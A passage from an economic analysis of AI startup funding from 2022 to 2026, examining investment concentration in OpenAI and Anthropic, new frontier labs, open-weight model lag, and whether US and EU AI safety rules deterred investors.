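OpenAI has since become less tied to a single supplier. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing and kept a stake of about 27% in the company. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Few startups could get such terms, because few could promise a cloud company that much business.

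### Where the investors' money went

PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) tracks venture deals in the United States. The average deal size and the funding for other startups in the table below are calculated from the *Monitor*'s totals.

| Period | AI startups' funding | AI deals | Average AI deal | Other startups' funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $84.1 billion | 5,220 | $16 million | $152.5 billion |
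| 2023 | $70.6 billion | 4,965 | $14 million | $95.6 billion |
| 2024 | $115.8 billion | 5,840 | $20 million | $99.4 billion |
| 2025 | $209.0 billion | 6,827 | $31 million | $110.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $355.9 billion | 3,258 | $109 million | $56.8 billion |

AI startups raised more in the first half of 2026 than in the two previous years combined, but the number of deals grew no faster than in 2025. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) implies an AI total of about $427 billion by the end of September. The headline sums somewhat overstate the new money. For example, Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier.

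Estimates of global AI funding vary by source. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the total at $123.6 billion in 2023 and $258.7 billion in 2025. It attributes only $35.3 billion of the 2025 total to generative AI companies, less than the $40 billion OpenAI alone raised that year, so that category must leave out some of the largest model developers' funding.

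The growth went mostly to a few companies. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), citing the research company CB Insights, reports that OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Together they raised 46% of the $495.5 billion invested in AI companies worldwide. The number of AI deals fell 21% from the same period of 2025.

Venture funding was most concentrated in the first quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving car company Waymo took 65% of the world's total, according to Mreža's *Unatoč svim rizicima AI i dalje privlači rekordne količine investicija* (2026). International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) notes that by the third quarter, money was also reaching a new group of companies. Still, 27 companies took about a third of that quarter's total, according to National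 Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026).

Smaller American startups are raising about as much money as before, but their share of the total has fallen sharply because a few giant rounds made the total so much larger. PitchBook-NVCA found that deals under $100 million, across all industries, brought in $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with about $94 billion in all of 2024 and $106 billion in all of 2025 (both estimated from its percentages).

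### New companies at the frontier

xAI is the strongest evidence that a new company can still reach the frontier. Elon Musk announced it in July 2023, and it trained its early models while Biden's order was in force. It raised $10 billion in 2025 and another $20 billion in early 2026. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, then absorbed it in a merger that valued it at $250 billion. The reporting duties evidently did not stop xAI, but few founders have Musk's fortune or his ability to raise money. His success shows that someone could enter under those rules, which is much weaker than showing that an ordinary founder could.

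Other new laboratories have raised less but still enough to train large models. Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and France's Mistral raised $3.5 billion. Moonshot AI, the Chinese startup behind the Kimi models, also raised $3.5 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). A year earlier, KPMG (2025) listed Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, among the companies raising large sums. At $2.82 per chip-hour, $3.5 billion would pay for almost 18 training runs of 10^26 FLOP if the company spent nothing on staff, experiments or serving customers.

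A large investment doesn't make a company a frontier developer. Safe Superintelligence raised its first billions without a product, and investors may partly be paying for famous founders. Still, these companies show that a very few companies outside the technology giants can now afford a first large training run.

### The lag of open-weight models

Axios reported that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026, despite American export controls on chips. This suggests that a company with less computing power can stay close behind the leaders, even if it can't overtake them.

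In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average on its index of capabilities. A year earlier, using different methods, it had estimated the gap at about a year. The gap varies a lot around these averages, narrowing when a strong open model appears and widening when a closed developer releases its next model.

Scores from September 2026 still show a clear gap between closed and open models. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open model, against 44 for Kimi K3. Converting the difference of about 12 points into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 46 on the same version of the index.

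Benchmarks may overstate how capable the followers' models are. A developer can tune a model for well-known tests, and distillation lets it benefit from a richer company's spending. If the leaders cut off access to their models, some followers might fall further behind. But customers care more about whether a cheap model can do their work than about how its developer caught up. Vipra and Korinek seem to have been right about strong competition behind the frontier.

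### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are a duopoly

Company valuations give some support to David Sacks's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly. By mid-2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion. PitchBook-NVCA listed the next most valuable private AI developer, the data company Databricks, at $134 billion. In early September, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

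But venture figures leave out much of the competition. Google and Meta pay for AI from their own profits, and xAI left the list when SpaceX absorbed it. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) reports that Google's parent planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, almost as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together raised in nine months. The leaders' positions have also changed since 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead and Anthropic was a much smaller challenger that depended on Google's money.

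OpenAI and Anthropic may well be a duopoly among independent companies that sell frontier models. The industry as a whole is better described as an oligopoly, a market with a few large producers. It is less concentrated than the natural monopoly Vipra and Korinek thought possible, perhaps because several companies were willing to lose money to avoid depending on a rival's model.

### Before and after the executive order

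Biden's order does not appear to have frightened investors, since that should have reduced funding or slowed its growth while the order was in force. American AI funding rose by 64% in 2024, the only full calendar year under the order, and by 80% in 2025, after Trump had revoked it. The number of AI deals rose by 18% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, so the revocation had no visible effect on how many AI startups found investors.

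The difference in dollar growth depends heavily on OpenAI, which raised $6.6 billion in its October 2024 round and $40 billion in a 2025 round. Without those two rounds, growth in 2025 would have been 55% rather than 80%, assuming PitchBook counted both in full.

Other startups offer a rough comparison, because the order's duties on model developers did not apply to them. Their funding grew by 4% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. AI funding grew faster than other funding by about 60 percentage points under the order and 70 points after it. This rules out a collapse in AI investment under the order, but such large swings could easily hide an effect of a few percentage points.

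First-time financings measure entry more directly. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* counted 5,392 startups in all industries raising their first venture money in 2022, 4,674 in 2023, 4,679 in 2024 and 4,154 in 2025. Most of the decline came before the order, and the count stayed level under it and fell again after Trump revoked it. The 2025 count was probably incomplete when PitchBook published it. PitchBook-NVCA later estimated 5,674 first financings in the first half of 2026, a record pace, but this estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier counts.

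None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of policy, because too much else changed. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had set off a rush into AI, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates until July 2023 and began cutting them in September 2024. On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that made many investors reconsider how much training had to cost. The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

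Investors may also have reacted before the law changed. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, so anyone who expected Trump to win could have ignored the order months before its repeal. The Commerce Department estimated that the order's duties applied to at most 15 companies, so even a large effect on them might be undetectable among thousands of deals.

The data also exclude companies that were never founded. A better study would survey investors about which proposals they rejected and why, or compare biology companies just above and below the order's much lower threshold for biological models.

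A binding law also does not appear to have cut off investment in Europe. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Mistral raised $2 billion in the following weeks, one of the three largest venture rounds of that quarter, according to The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025). It raised its $3.5 billion in the quarter when the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. Mistral might have raised more without the law, and it is an unusually attractive investment because European governments and companies want a local alternative to American models.

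### Startups that build on other companies' models

Most AI startups never face the cost of training a frontier model. PitchBook-NVCA explains that founders can build on foundation models and that AI coding tools make products cheaper to develop. American AI startups completed 3,258 deals in the first half of 2026. Even if all 15 of Commerce's companies had been startups and each had closed a deal in that period, they would have made up fewer than one in 200 of those deals. Total startup funding is therefore almost no evidence of whether a safety rule keeps new companies from training frontier models.

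Some startups fall between the two groups because they train specialized models. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) describes young companies building foundation models for cyber defence. These companies may need far less computing power than OpenAI, though the 2026 federal review could still cover their models.

For the typical startup, raising money is a bigger obstacle than frontier safety law. Help Net Security reports figures from the investment firm DataTribe showing that a company used to need about $1 million in annual recurring revenue to raise a Series A, usually the first large round after seed funding. It now needs about $3 million in revenue to raise a strong one. More startups are raising seed money, but the number of Series A deals has barely changed since early 2025, so more of them will fail to raise a Series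 A.

Startups that build on other companies' models also depend on those companies' decisions. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old maker of coding software, for $60 billion. Cursor's customers used OpenAI's models, among others, and SpaceX owned one of OpenAI's competitors. In August, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because of the purchase, and proposed 12 November as the date. No safety rule required OpenAI to do this. A startup without SpaceX's money or models would have found it much harder to replace such an important supplier.
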